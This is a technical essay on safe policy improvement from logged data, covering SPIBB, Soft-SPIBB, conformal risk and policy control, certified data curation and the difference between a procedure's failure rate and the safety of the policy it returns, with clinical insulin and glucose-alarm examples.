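Action 4 looks best, but its estimate comes from too few observations, so the algorithm leaves its probability at 0.2. The algorithm moves action 2's probability to action 3, the better of the two well-observed actions. The relaxed variant may also lower the probability of a rarely seen action, and here it drops action 1. The theorem below does not cover that variant.

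This rule addresses a common failure of learning from logs. A baseline policy takes some actions very rarely, so even a large log may contain only one or two examples of each. If those examples happened to turn out well, an ordinary algorithm will learn a policy that relies on those actions.

For SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ

where

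ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] · √[(2 / N∧) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)] − (estimated improvement)

Here V_max is the largest possible size of an expected return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated improvement is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the fitted model.

The proof first bounds the error in the estimated effects of all well-observed pairs at once. The factor 2^|S| arises because this bound must cover every possible set of next states. Rarely seen actions need no separate estimates, because the new policy and the baseline take them with the same probabilities. The proof treats a well-observed action and any rarely seen actions that follow it as one longer action, so the log has to come from the baseline. If the error is at most η per action, the estimated performance of any permitted policy is off by at most 2ηV_max/(1 − γ). The estimates for the new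 policy and the baseline can both be off by this much, which gives the factor of 4.

The proof of Laroche and colleagues' bounds uses no prior, and its 1 − δ is a probability over random draws of the log, as in the Seldonian constraint. They nevertheless call the bounds Bayesian and start from a requirement on the probability that the policy is good given the log.

### The threshold that the theorem needs

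One of the experiments used a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Suppose a user wants the new policy to be at most 0.1 worse than the baseline, with δ = 0.05. Ignoring the estimated improvement and solving the formula for N∧ gives

N∧ = 32V_max² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) = 1,280,000 × 25.6 ≈ 32.8 million

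The log would have to contain 32.8 million examples of an action in a given state before the algorithm could change the probability of taking that action in that state. Covering all 100 state-action pairs would take at least 3.3 billion steps.

The experiments used thresholds between 5 and 20.

| Threshold N∧ | Margin ζ before subtracting the estimated improvement |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
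| 2.05 million | 0.4 |
| 32.8 million | 0.1 |

Returns in this grid lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be more than 0.4 worse than the baseline. A guarantee that the loss is at most 128 therefore rules out nothing. Subtracting the estimated improvement lowers that bound by at most 1, which is too little to help. The theorem begins to rule out possible losses only when the threshold reaches about 2 million.

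SPIBB's policies nevertheless performed well. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs, trained a policy on each, and averaged performance over the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline except with very low thresholds and logs of only ten trajectories. Unrestricted optimisation in the fitted model often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with large logs. In randomly generated environments with 50 states and a near-optimal baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms remained safe by this measure. The relaxed variant, which has no theorem, was usually safer and performed better than the version that has one.

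Laroche and colleagues also adapted the method to neural networks in a simulated helicopter task. The helicopter's position and speed vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and they therefore replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contained. An ordinary deep learning algorithm did worse than the baseline on average. With thresholds of 8 or more, the adapted SPIBB beat the baseline both on average and over the worst 10% of runs. The theorem does not apply to this version because it requires a finite number of states and actual counts.

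### Soft-SPIBB and its correction

SPIBB treats a pair seen 19 times very differently from one seen 20 times. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where π_b is the baseline and e(s, a) is the error limit for the pair. Suppose the budget is 0.2. The algorithm can move all the probability from one action to another if both have error limits of 0.1. If the second action has an error limit of 0.9, it can move only 20 percentage points.

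Nadjahi and colleagues described the resulting Soft-SPIBB algorithms as provably safe. Their theorem assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a trajectory. Specifically, the expected error limit at the next step must be at most κ times the present one, for some κ below 1/γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, κ must be below about 1.05.

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. For example, a state might have one action that leads to one of four end states with equal probability. If the log contains 100 visits to the first state, each end state gets about 25. Error limits shrink with the square root of the count, so the limits at the end states are about twice as large as at the first state, and κ would have to be at least 2. They prove that with n end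 states the ratio is at least √n, however the visits are distributed. For any discount factor above 0.707, two end states are enough to break the assumption.

The failure also occurs outside special constructions. In the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues looked for a baseline and a log that satisfied the assumption for every pair. They found none for any discount factor above 0.6. Nadjahi and colleagues' theorem is still valid, but its assumption will rarely hold in practice.

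The repair adds a second requirement. In every state, the new policy's actions must have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's:

Σₐ Q̂(s, a)π(a|s) ≥ Σₐ Q̂(s, a)π_b(a|s)

Nadjahi and colleagues also had a theorem for policies of this kind, but their algorithms met its condition only if they stopped after one round of improvement. Scholl and colleagues also changed how Q̂ is computed. The earlier theorem applied Hoeffding's inequality to values calculated from a fitted model. Scholl and colleagues saw no way to justify this, because such values are not simple averages of independent samples, so they averaged the returns that followed each state-action pair in the log.

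The new proof uses Kakade and Langford's identity. The second requirement ensures that the new policy's estimated advantage over the baseline is at least zero in every state. The budget limits the estimate's error to εG_max, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. Because both bounds hold in every state, the proof needs no penalty for a change in how often the policy visits each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is therefore at most εG_max/(1 − γ).

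This theorem requires the returns averaged for each pair to be independent. Returns that start at different points of the same trajectory usually aren't independent, because they overlap.

Scholl and colleagues then tested whether the bounds are useful in Wet Chicken, a benchmark in which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but has to start again upstream if it goes over. The baseline's performance was 29.5, and the best possible was 43.1. They allowed a loss of up to 8, so the guaranteed performance was 21.5. They could not include SPIBB because, for the same margin, they calculated a threshold of about 1.83 million (their formula actually gives 2.07 million at δ = 0.05). With that threshold, SPIBB would have returned the baseline unless the log had far more than 10 million observations.

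The table shows average performance over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs:

| Steps in the log | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With 5,000 steps, none of the algorithms improved noticeably on the baseline. The repaired algorithm did much better with Maurer and Pontil's inequality than with Hoeffding's, but it still needed hundreds of thousands of steps for a problem with 25 states. DUIPI, an older method, estimates the variance of each action's value and favours actions with low variance. It had the best results with large logs, but its bounds are approximate because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between them. All the bounds held in every run, which suggests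 they are looser than necessary.

### Tighter bounds and wider settings

Much of SPIBB's very large threshold comes from the factor 2^|S|, which contributes 17.3 of the 25.6 in the logarithm for the 25-state grid. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) lowers the threshold by rewriting the environment in the proof. It replaces each step that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-outcome steps, so the bound no longer has to cover every set of next states. It also uses tighter confidence intervals for two-outcome events. The SPIBB algorithm stays the same, and on standard benchmarks it needed substantially less data for the same guarantee.

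Even if the first change removed the factor 2^|S| entirely, the threshold for the grid would fall only from 32.8 million to 10.6 million. The rest comes mainly from 1/[ζ²(1 − γ)²], which is needed because small errors at every step could all push the return in the same direction. Accepting a larger margin ζ helps more, since doubling it reduces the threshold by a factor of four.

SPIBB also requires the baseline's action probabilities, which nobody may have recorded if the log comes from doctors' decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from how often each action appears in each state. This adds 2δ′ to the failure probability, where δ′ is a second parameter that the user chooses, and it adds to the margin

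[2R_max / (1 − γ)] · √[(3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N)]

where N is the number of trajectories. For the grid, with δ′ = 0.01, keeping this extra loss to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories. Part of the proof also treats the estimated baseline as if it had generated the log. In the experiments, the estimate cost little performance compared with knowing the true baseline.

A single return can hide a trade-off between kinds of harm, so Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to several rewards in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*. The user sets the relative importance of the rewards, and the new policy must, with high probability, do at least as well as the baseline on each one. They tested the method on a grid and on hospital records of sepsis treatment.

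All these theorems are for environments with a finite number of states that the algorithm can count. Larger problems need *function approximation*, where a neural network or another formula estimates values for states that may not appear in the log. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that conservative policy iteration and its extension, Safe Policy Iteration, still had no versions with function approximation that guaranteed an improvement at every step. Even with unlimited data, errors in the approximated values can make the policy oscillate or get worse, so a larger N∧ would not solve the problem.

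### What supports a threshold of ten?

At the thresholds people use, the theorems give no useful limit on the loss. The same problem arises with δ, the allowed probability of failure. In their main comparison, Scholl and colleagues chose the parameters that performed best, which for the Soft-SPIBB algorithms meant δ = 1, where the guarantee holds with probability at least zero. Laroche and colleagues likewise ran the 2015 candidate-and-test method at its best-performing value, δ = 0.9, which would allow it to fail on 90% of logs.

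The case for a threshold of 10 is therefore experimental. Hundreds of thousands of simulated logs are good evidence about the environments that produced them, but the researchers could compare thresholds only because they knew each policy's true performance. A clinic with one log doesn't know this, and its patients may differ from a small grid in important ways. For instance, an action might usually be harmless but cause a severe reaction once in 200 uses, and ten good outcomes in a row would be enough for SPIBB to start recommending it.

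Even with a threshold as low as ten, the finished policy always gives actions seen fewer than ten times exactly the baseline's probability, which anyone can check by comparing the two policies with the log. This rules out a policy built around an action that was tried once and happened to work, but it doesn't limit the harm from actions tried ten times or more. To get a proven limit on the loss at a realistic sample size, the clinic can treat SPIBB's output as a candidate and test it on held-out data.

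## What does a guarantee of average risk promise?

Most of the guarantees so far limit how often a procedure may fail. A clinic can instead ask for a limit on average harm, averaged over both the data the procedure might have received and future cases. This limit needs far less data, but the harm could be spread evenly or come from a few very bad policies.

### Conformal risk control

Suppose a glucose monitor sounds an alarm whenever it predicts a reading below a threshold λ. The day's loss is the share of low-glucose episodes that the alarm missed, or zero if there were none. Raising λ produces more alarms, so it can lower the loss but never raise it. A clinic wants the lowest λ that keeps the expected loss at or below α = 0.05.

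Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, solved this problem with a short calculation. The clinic needs n calibration days that played no part in building the predictor. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on those days and B the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

This amounts to adding one imaginary day with the worst possible loss. With 99 days and B = 1, the losses can add up to at most 4, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. If λ̂ is the chosen threshold and L the loss on the next day, the guarantee is

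E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α

The proof requires the days to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent days from the same source meet this condition. The proof uses a threshold λ′, the smallest one whose average loss over all 100 days, including the next day, is at most 5%. This threshold does not depend on the order of the days, and the next day is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most 5%. The clinic cannot compute λ′ because it cannot see the next day. It assumes the worst about that day instead, so its own threshold λ̂ is never below λ′. Since a higher threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss at λ̂ is also at most 5%.

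The imaginary day adds only 0.01 to the clinic's average. Hoeffding's margin for 99 days at δ = 0.05 is 0.12, so no threshold could pass a high-confidence limit of 5% with that inequality, even if the alarm missed nothing. Conformal risk control can work with as few as 19 days. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, it reduces to *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

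### What the average hides

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expectation in this guarantee is over both the calibration data and the new case. But a clinic calibrates its alarm once and then uses that alarm every day. Each possible calibration data set would have given an alarm with its own true risk, and the guarantee limits only the average of those risks. All of the following satisfy α = 0.05:

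| Risk of the calibrated alarm | Average risk |
|---|---|
| 5% after every calibration | 5% |
| 2% after half of calibrations, 8% after the other half | 5% |
| 0% after 19 calibrations in 20, 100% after the other one | 5% |

In the last row, one clinic in twenty gets an alarm that misses every episode. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, examined which conformal methods can fail this way. *Split* methods, which calibrate on data not used to train the predictor, cannot come close to this failure when the calibration set is large. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ use all the data for both training and calibration. Bian and Barber proved that, when these methods are used with some learning algorithms and the sample is large, a share of nearly α of data sets gives predictions that are almost always wrong.

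Angelopoulos and colleagues found a more ordinary amount of variation when they calibrated a program that marks polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, each with 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing, the average miss rate was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points. If the rates were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images, but the method isn't designed to keep the risk below α in every calibration.

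### Marginal and conditional guarantees

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, classified guarantees by what they hold fixed. Three of his cases matter most here:

| Guarantee | What it holds fixed | What it would mean for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Nothing | The average risk is at most 5% across all the alarms that clinics might calibrate |
| Conditional on the calibration data | The data, and therefore the alarm | This alarm has a risk of at most 5% over its future days |
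| Conditional on the situation | The features of the new case | The risk is at most 5% on a night that follows heavy exercise |

No method can be certain of the second guarantee, because the calibration data may be misleading. It therefore comes with a failure probability δ and has the same form as a Seldonian constraint. For yes-or-no errors and split calibration, Vovk proved that a method with a marginal error rate of ε has, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, an error rate of at most

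ε + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 calibration cases, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the simple formula gives a limit of 8.9%, and the exact version gives about 6.2%. A clinic that wants 95% confidence in a limit of 5% can solve the simple formula for ε and calibrate at ε = 0.011.

Guarantees for particular situations are harder to obtain. Vovk gives the example of a method with an error rate of 10% for men and 0% for women, where both groups might object to calling 5% the probability of error. Calibrating on each group separately can correct this if each group has enough cases. This doesn't work for every exact combination of glucose level, meal size and recent exercise, because no combination recurs. Vovk showed that a method guaranteeing coverage of 1 − ε for every such combination, without assumptions about the distribution, must usually give infinitely wide prediction intervals.

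### Capping how far a new policy can move

An alarm has a threshold that makes every loss smaller as it rises. A policy usually has nothing comparable, because a given dose either causes harm or does not. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Drew Prinster and colleagues therefore adjust how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. Their method has five steps:

1. Start with a safe policy π₀ whose expected loss is at most α, and reserve some of its logged actions and losses for calibration.
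2. Train a new policy π₁ by any method.
3. For each possible cap β, form a policy π_β by giving every action the smaller of π₁(a|x) and β · π₀(a|x), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Beginning with the smallest β, use importance weights to estimate the risk of π_β from the calibration data, adding an imaginary case with the worst loss and the largest weight. Stop when the estimate exceeds α and keep the last β that passed.
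5. Run the policy with that β.

In the earlier example of the calculator with two pairs of settings, the safe policy is the old one, which chooses A on 80% of days and B on 20%. The new policy chooses B on 90% of days. If 2% of days with A and 8% of days with B are bad, the safe policy's risk is 3.2% and the new policy's is 7.4%, so at α = 0.05 the clinic cannot use the new policy as it is.

| Cap β | Probability of A | Probability of B | True risk |
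|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 6.8% |
| 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 7.4% |

The smallest cap reproduces the safe policy and the largest reproduces the new one. If the clinic knew the true risks, it could use β = 0.5. If it instead had 1,000 calibration days whose frequencies matched the true ones, adding the imaginary bad day would lower β to about 0.43, and the calculator would choose B on 46% of days.

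The calculator can run this policy using *rejection sampling*. It draws a pair of settings from the safe policy, always accepts B, accepts A only 29% of the time, and draws again after a rejection. With two actions, it could compute the final probabilities directly. But a language model has too many possible answers to add up their capped probabilities. Rejection sampling avoids that sum, but it takes extra computation because the model generates answers that it then discards.

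### When a tighter cap raises the risk

In the example above, the risk falls steadily as β falls, but this isn't always the case. Suppose there are three pairs of settings, A, B and C, and only B is dangerous, causing a bad day 20% of the time. The safe policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.06, 0.10 and 0.84.

| Cap β | A | B | C | True risk |
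|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 7.7% |
| 4.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 2.0% |

The new policy is the safest of the three, but tightening its cap to 0.5 nearly quadruples the risk. The tighter cap limits C's probability, and the rescaling shifts much of C's probability to B.

This breaks the last step of the proof of conformal risk control, which assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B for any α. They therefore replaced each loss with the largest loss at any equally or more cautious setting, which restores the guarantee but can make the method very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares correcting each loss with correcting the average loss in the same way, which gives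 a risk curve that is never higher. The 2022 version of the second method was guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data.

Prinster and colleagues search upwards from the safe policy and require every cap up to the chosen one to pass. In the example with three settings, the search stops well before 0.5, so the clinic never reaches the new policy that would have been safest.

The search alone does not restore the guarantee. Someone who could see every case, including the next one, would choose a cap that keeps the average loss within α, and any smaller cap would also do so if it didn't depend on which case came last. The actual choice is at least as cautious, but it changes slightly depending on which cases are in the calibration set. Prinster and colleagues construct three loss functions for which this dependence makes the expected loss 1.5α, because each has its largest loss at exactly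 the setting that calibration on the other two would select.

Their theorem therefore includes a term for instability. If replacing one calibration case changes β by a fraction ε on average, relative to its size, then

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with β. The cap ensures this, since raising β by 1% changes no action's probability by more than about 1%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses stability in a similar way for losses that depend on a setting, and treats the original method as the special case with zero instability.

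The theorem assumes exact importance weights. When the calibration data come from several earlier policies, exact weights take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

### Medical answers, data selection and sequence design

In their first experiment, Prinster and colleagues filtered false claims out of medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The filter removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can increase this share. For example, if an answer has one true claim and one false one, removing the true one raises the share from 50% to 100%. They used a version of their method that adjusts the threshold instead of a policy. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims was at or below the target for every target they tried. The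 method also kept at least as many true claims as two more conservative methods, and often many more.

In the second experiment, a program selected which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. It favoured records whose values were most uncertain, which were also most likely to violate an artificial constraint. With α = 0.2, the method kept the violation rate at its target while the program's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any control, possibly because the program selected fewer records that broke the constraint.

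The third experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Without control, more than 80% of its sequences soon became infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control. A limit of 60% is reasonable when a failure only wastes a laboratory test, but much too high when a failure means a harmful dose. All three experiments measured average rates, which the theorem covers, and they provide little information about how often a single calibration gives a policy with risk well above α.

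### Average risk and Seldonian constraints

Prinster and colleagues compare their guarantee with the Seldonian one and conclude that neither is always stronger. Suppose a Seldonian algorithm keeps the risk at or below 5% with probability 95%. If the policies from the other 5% of data sets always cause harm, the average risk can be as high as 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.75%. Conversely, a method could return a policy with a risk of 5.2% on 96% of data sets and a harmless one on the rest. Its average risk would be just under 5%, although nearly all its policies would exceed 5%.

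A limit on average risk provides some protection against extreme failures. If the average risk is at most 5%, no more than 10% of calibrations can give a policy with a risk of 50% or higher, because a larger share would push the average above 5%.

Prinster and colleagues consider the main difference to be that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that another algorithm trained. This difference seems smaller than they suggest, because a clinic could choose β on one part of its log and test the capped policy on the rest. This would give the clinic a high-confidence guarantee, though it would require more data.

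They also write that their guarantee applies to the chosen policy itself. This is true in the sense that the theorem accounts for using the calibration data to choose β. But as they acknowledge, the guarantee is marginal, so it does not limit the risk of the policy that a particular calibration produced. They consider it suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a single action in a specific situation.

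### Certifying the training data

A guarantee can also apply to the data a policy learns from. Haroon and Fleming's *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026) selects the safer trajectories from a log and trains a policy to imitate them. It needs only judgments of which of two short clips looks safer, plus yes-or-no labels on 200 random trajectories for whether each one's total cost exceeded a budget. Most methods for safe learning from logs need a cost for every step.

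A neural network learns from the comparisons to give each state a safety score, and a trajectory's score is the average over its states. The algorithm first selects the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores and uses the labelled ones among them to test whether at most a fraction α of the selection is unsafe. It repeats the test on larger and larger selections, up to 70% of the trajectories, stops at the first failure, and returns the largest selection that passed. With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, a selection that contains 30 labelled trajectories passes if at most 4 of them are unsafe. If the first test fails, the algorithm issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

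The guarantee is

Pr(the algorithm issues a certificate and more than a fraction α of the selection is unsafe) ≤ δ

The probability here is over which 200 trajectories receive labels. The guarantee limits how often the algorithm wrongly certifies a *training set*. Haroon and Fleming emphasise that they only measure the policy's cost and do not certify the policy.

The method was tested on fifteen simulated robot tasks, with comparisons and labels taken from the simulator's cost function. In twelve tasks, the average cost over five trained policies was within the budget. Imitating every trajectory in the log achieved this in only two tasks. Imitating the trajectories known to be safe also achieved it in twelve, but this requires a label for each one. Only four tasks received a certificate, partly because the test treats a trajectory as completely unsafe even if its cost is 26 and the budget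 is 25.

Mostly safe training data can still produce an unsafe policy, as happened in the Swimmer task. Only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, below the 25% limit, though the algorithm had not certified this selection. Policies that imitated these trajectories had an average cost of 59, against a budget of 20. A larger selection lowered the cost to 15, so the first was probably too small to learn from. In the other two failures, policies exceeded the budget even when they imitated only safe trajectories.

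Haroon and Fleming also retrained another learning algorithm, the Constrained Decision Transformer, on selections from the four certified tasks. The method normally uses a cost for every step. All 36 runs stayed within budget, including those on two navigation tasks where the method had exceeded the budget by nearly 50% when trained on the full log.

### Five training seeds, one deployed policy

Haroon and Fleming also evaluated the finished policies. For each task, they trained five policies with different *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices during training, and ran each policy for 100 episodes. They pooled the 500 episodes to compute a 90% confidence upper bound on the probability that an episode exceeds the budget.

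For a task called PointCircle1, the bound on the probability of exceeding the cost budget of 25 was 28.9%. Because the five policies contributed equally to the data, this bound applies to someone who picks one of the five at random and runs it for one episode. A company would normally deploy one policy and keep using it. When Haroon and Fleming ran each policy for 2,000 more episodes, three had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, and the other two had average costs of 27.6 and 59.1. The worst policy had a median cost of 54, so it exceeded the budget in at least half its episodes, far more often than the pooled bound of 28.9%. PointCircle1 still counts as one of the twelve safe tasks because the average cost across all five policies was 21.

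Pooling across tasks hides even more variation. Haroon and Fleming report a bound of 22.4% for all fifteen tasks together, compared with 62.7% for imitating the whole log. These figures compare the two methods fairly, but the bounds for individual tasks range from 0.5% to 86.7%.

The remedy is to compute a separate bound for each policy. Haroon and Fleming used the 2,000 additional episodes to calculate 90% upper bounds on each policy's expected cost. The bounds for all five policies were within the budget in ten tasks. The bound for the worst PointCircle1 policy was 65.8. They also checked whether they could have identified the bad seeds in advance from the selected training data. The size of the selection, the share of the log kept and the fraction of unsafe trajectories each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost, too little to identify a bad policy without running it.

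## If the procedure errs at most 5% of the time, how safe is the policy it returned?

Haroon and Fleming could tell safe policies from unsafe ones because a simulator let them run each policy 2,000 more times. A patient who receives a new insulin calculator usually has only the algorithm's guarantee that it returns an unsafe calculator with probability at most 5%. That bound applies before the algorithm runs. Once the algorithm has returned a calculator instead of No Solution Found (NSF), the probability that the calculator is unsafe can be very different.

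### Counting the returned policies

Take an algorithm that proposes one candidate and tests it on held-out data. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ, but the patient wants to know the reverse, which is how probable it is that a candidate is unsafe once it has passed. Working that out takes two more numbers. Let q be the share of runs in which the candidate is unsafe, and let w be the probability that a safe candidate passes. The algorithm then returns an unsafe policy on at most qδ of its runs and a safe one on (1 − q)w of them, so

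unsafe share of returned policies ≤ qδ / (qδ + (1 − q)w)

Suppose a hospital runs the algorithm for 1,000 patients with δ = 0.05. The logs are short, so 90% of the candidates are unsafe and a safe candidate passes only half the time.

| Candidate | Number | Returned | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | up to 45 | at least 855 |
| Safe | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | up to 95 | at least 905 |

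The algorithm errs on 4.5% of its runs, which is within its guarantee, but 45 of the 95 calculators it returns, or 47%, are unsafe. The error rate is much lower because its denominator also includes the 905 patients who keep their old calculators.

A simpler limit applies to every procedure guarantee, whether or not the algorithm tests a single candidate. If r is the probability that the algorithm returns a policy, then

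Pr(unsafe | returned) = Pr(returned and unsafe) / r ≤ δ / r

In the example, r is 0.095 and the limit is 53%. When r is no larger than δ, the limit is 100%, so it provides no guarantee. An algorithm could ignore its data, return a dangerous policy on a random 5% of runs, and return NSF on the rest. It would satisfy the Seldonian constraint in every environment, even though every policy it returned would be unsafe.

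The same can happen with a reasonable algorithm. Suppose a patient's old settings are better than every other pair. Then q is 1, because any new calculator the algorithm returns is a mistake, even though it returns one for at most 5% of the logs the patient might have produced.

### When the gap is small

With δ fixed at 0.05, the unsafe share depends on how good the candidates are and how often the test recognises a safe one:

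| Unsafe candidates (q) | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 90% | 33% | 47% | 82% |
| 99% | 85% | 91% | 98% |

Let q be the fraction of candidates that are unsafe and w the fraction of safe candidates that pass the test. At most 5% of returned policies are unsafe whenever w is at least 0.95q/(1 − q). If a tenth of the candidates are unsafe, the test only has to pass about 11% of the safe ones. If half are unsafe, it has to pass 95% of them. Short logs raise q because the search finds poorer candidates, and they lower w because the test has wider margins.

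Thomas and colleagues' insulin experiment was probably in the favourable part of the table. Judging by the comparison algorithm's violation rate, q was about 5% by the time their algorithm was returning policies often. If w was about one half, around 0.5% of the returned policies were unsafe. This estimate is rough because the experiment tested 27 candidates at once.

Nobody outside a simulator observes q or w, but a hospital with many patients can count how often the algorithm returns a policy. For an algorithm with a single held-out test, that count gives a better limit than δ/r. At least 95% of unsafe candidates fail, and only a share 1 − r of all candidates fail, so q can't be more than (1 − r)/(1 − δ). Therefore

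unsafe share ≤ δ(1 − r) / (r(1 − δ))

If 80% of patients get a new calculator, at most 1.3% of those calculators are unsafe, apart from chance variation in the counts, but the limit rises to 47% if only 10% of patients get one. A high return rate is itself reassuring, because a valid test would have rejected most of the candidates if many had been unsafe.

These limits also assume that every unsafe candidate passes as often as the test allows, but only candidates very close to the safety threshold do. With normally distributed estimates, a candidate whose true performance is one standard error below the threshold passes about 0.4% of the time. If all 900 unsafe candidates were like that, the hospital would return about 4 of them along with the 50 safe ones, so about 7% of the returned policies would be unsafe. The unsafe policies that pass are therefore mostly just below the threshold. A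 policy far below it can still pass if the harm it causes is severe but rare, because a short log may contain no instance of that harm.

### What 95% means once the data are in

Statisticians have argued about this kind of gap since Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s. Neyman asked whether the true value has a 95% probability of lying in a 95% interval once that interval has been computed from a sample. "The answer is obviously in the negative", he wrote in 1937 (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, 2016). For Neyman, a scientist who uses the interval decides to act as if it contains the true value, and the 95% is how often acting this way succeeds. In 2006, the statistician David Cox similarly described a confidence limit as one of a hypothetical long run of statements, a known proportion of which are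 true (as adapted in *Can’t Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher*, 2016).

Morey and colleagues use the name "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the inference that, because a procedure succeeds 95% of the time, a particular interval it produced is 95% certain to contain the true value. Their main example is a lost submersible, 10 metres long with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle, that releases two bubbles from random points along its length. The rescuers see where the bubbles surface and want a procedure whose intervals contain the hatch half the time. One such procedure gives the interval 1.46 metres either side of the midpoint between the bubbles. Another gives the interval from one bubble to the other, which works because the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch half the time.

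Both are correct 50% procedures. But the rescuers can also see how far apart the bubbles are:

| 50% procedure | Contains the hatch, over all bubble pairs | Bubbles 0.5 m apart | Bubbles 9 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint ± 1.46 m | 50% | 31% | 100% |
| From bubble to bubble | 50% | 5% | 100% |

When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends of the craft, so the hatch is close to the midpoint between them and both intervals are sure to contain it. When they are half a metre apart, they could have come from almost anywhere on the craft. Anyone who reports 50% confidence in either case is ignoring the distance between the bubbles. The patient who reports 95% confidence in a returned calculator makes a similar mistake, because the 95% includes all the runs that returned nothing.

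### Betting against a confidence level

Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned this complaint into a test. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, explains it as a game. One player announces a 95% interval after each experiment and offers odds of 19 to 1 that it contains the true value. The other player sees the same data, knows no more about the true value, and may choose when to bet. Suppose that for some set of outcomes the intervals are right less than 95% of the time, by at least some fixed amount and *whatever the true value is*. The second player can then win in the long run by betting against the interval whenever one of those outcomes occurs. Buehler called such a set a *relevant subset*. A relevant subset can also have the opposite bias, with intervals that are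 right more than 95% of the time.

Cousins gives an example from particle physics. The true value μ can't be negative, but noise can make the measured value x negative. The standard 95% upper limit is x + 1.64σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If x is below −1.64σ, the limit is negative and must be wrong. When x < 0, the limit is right at most 90% of the time, so someone who bets against it only in those cases, at the 19-to-1 odds implied by 95%, will make money in the long run.

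The same betting game applies to a safety guarantee. The statement "this run did not return an unsafe policy" has a nominal probability of 95%, but it is always true on runs that return NSF. A player who bets on it only on those runs, at the odds implied by 95%, wins every time in every environment where NSF can occur, so the NSF runs are a relevant subset. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* treats this direction of bias as usually less serious, because the procedure is only conservative. The bias matters more here because NSF runs may make up most of the 95% of runs that don't return an unsafe policy.

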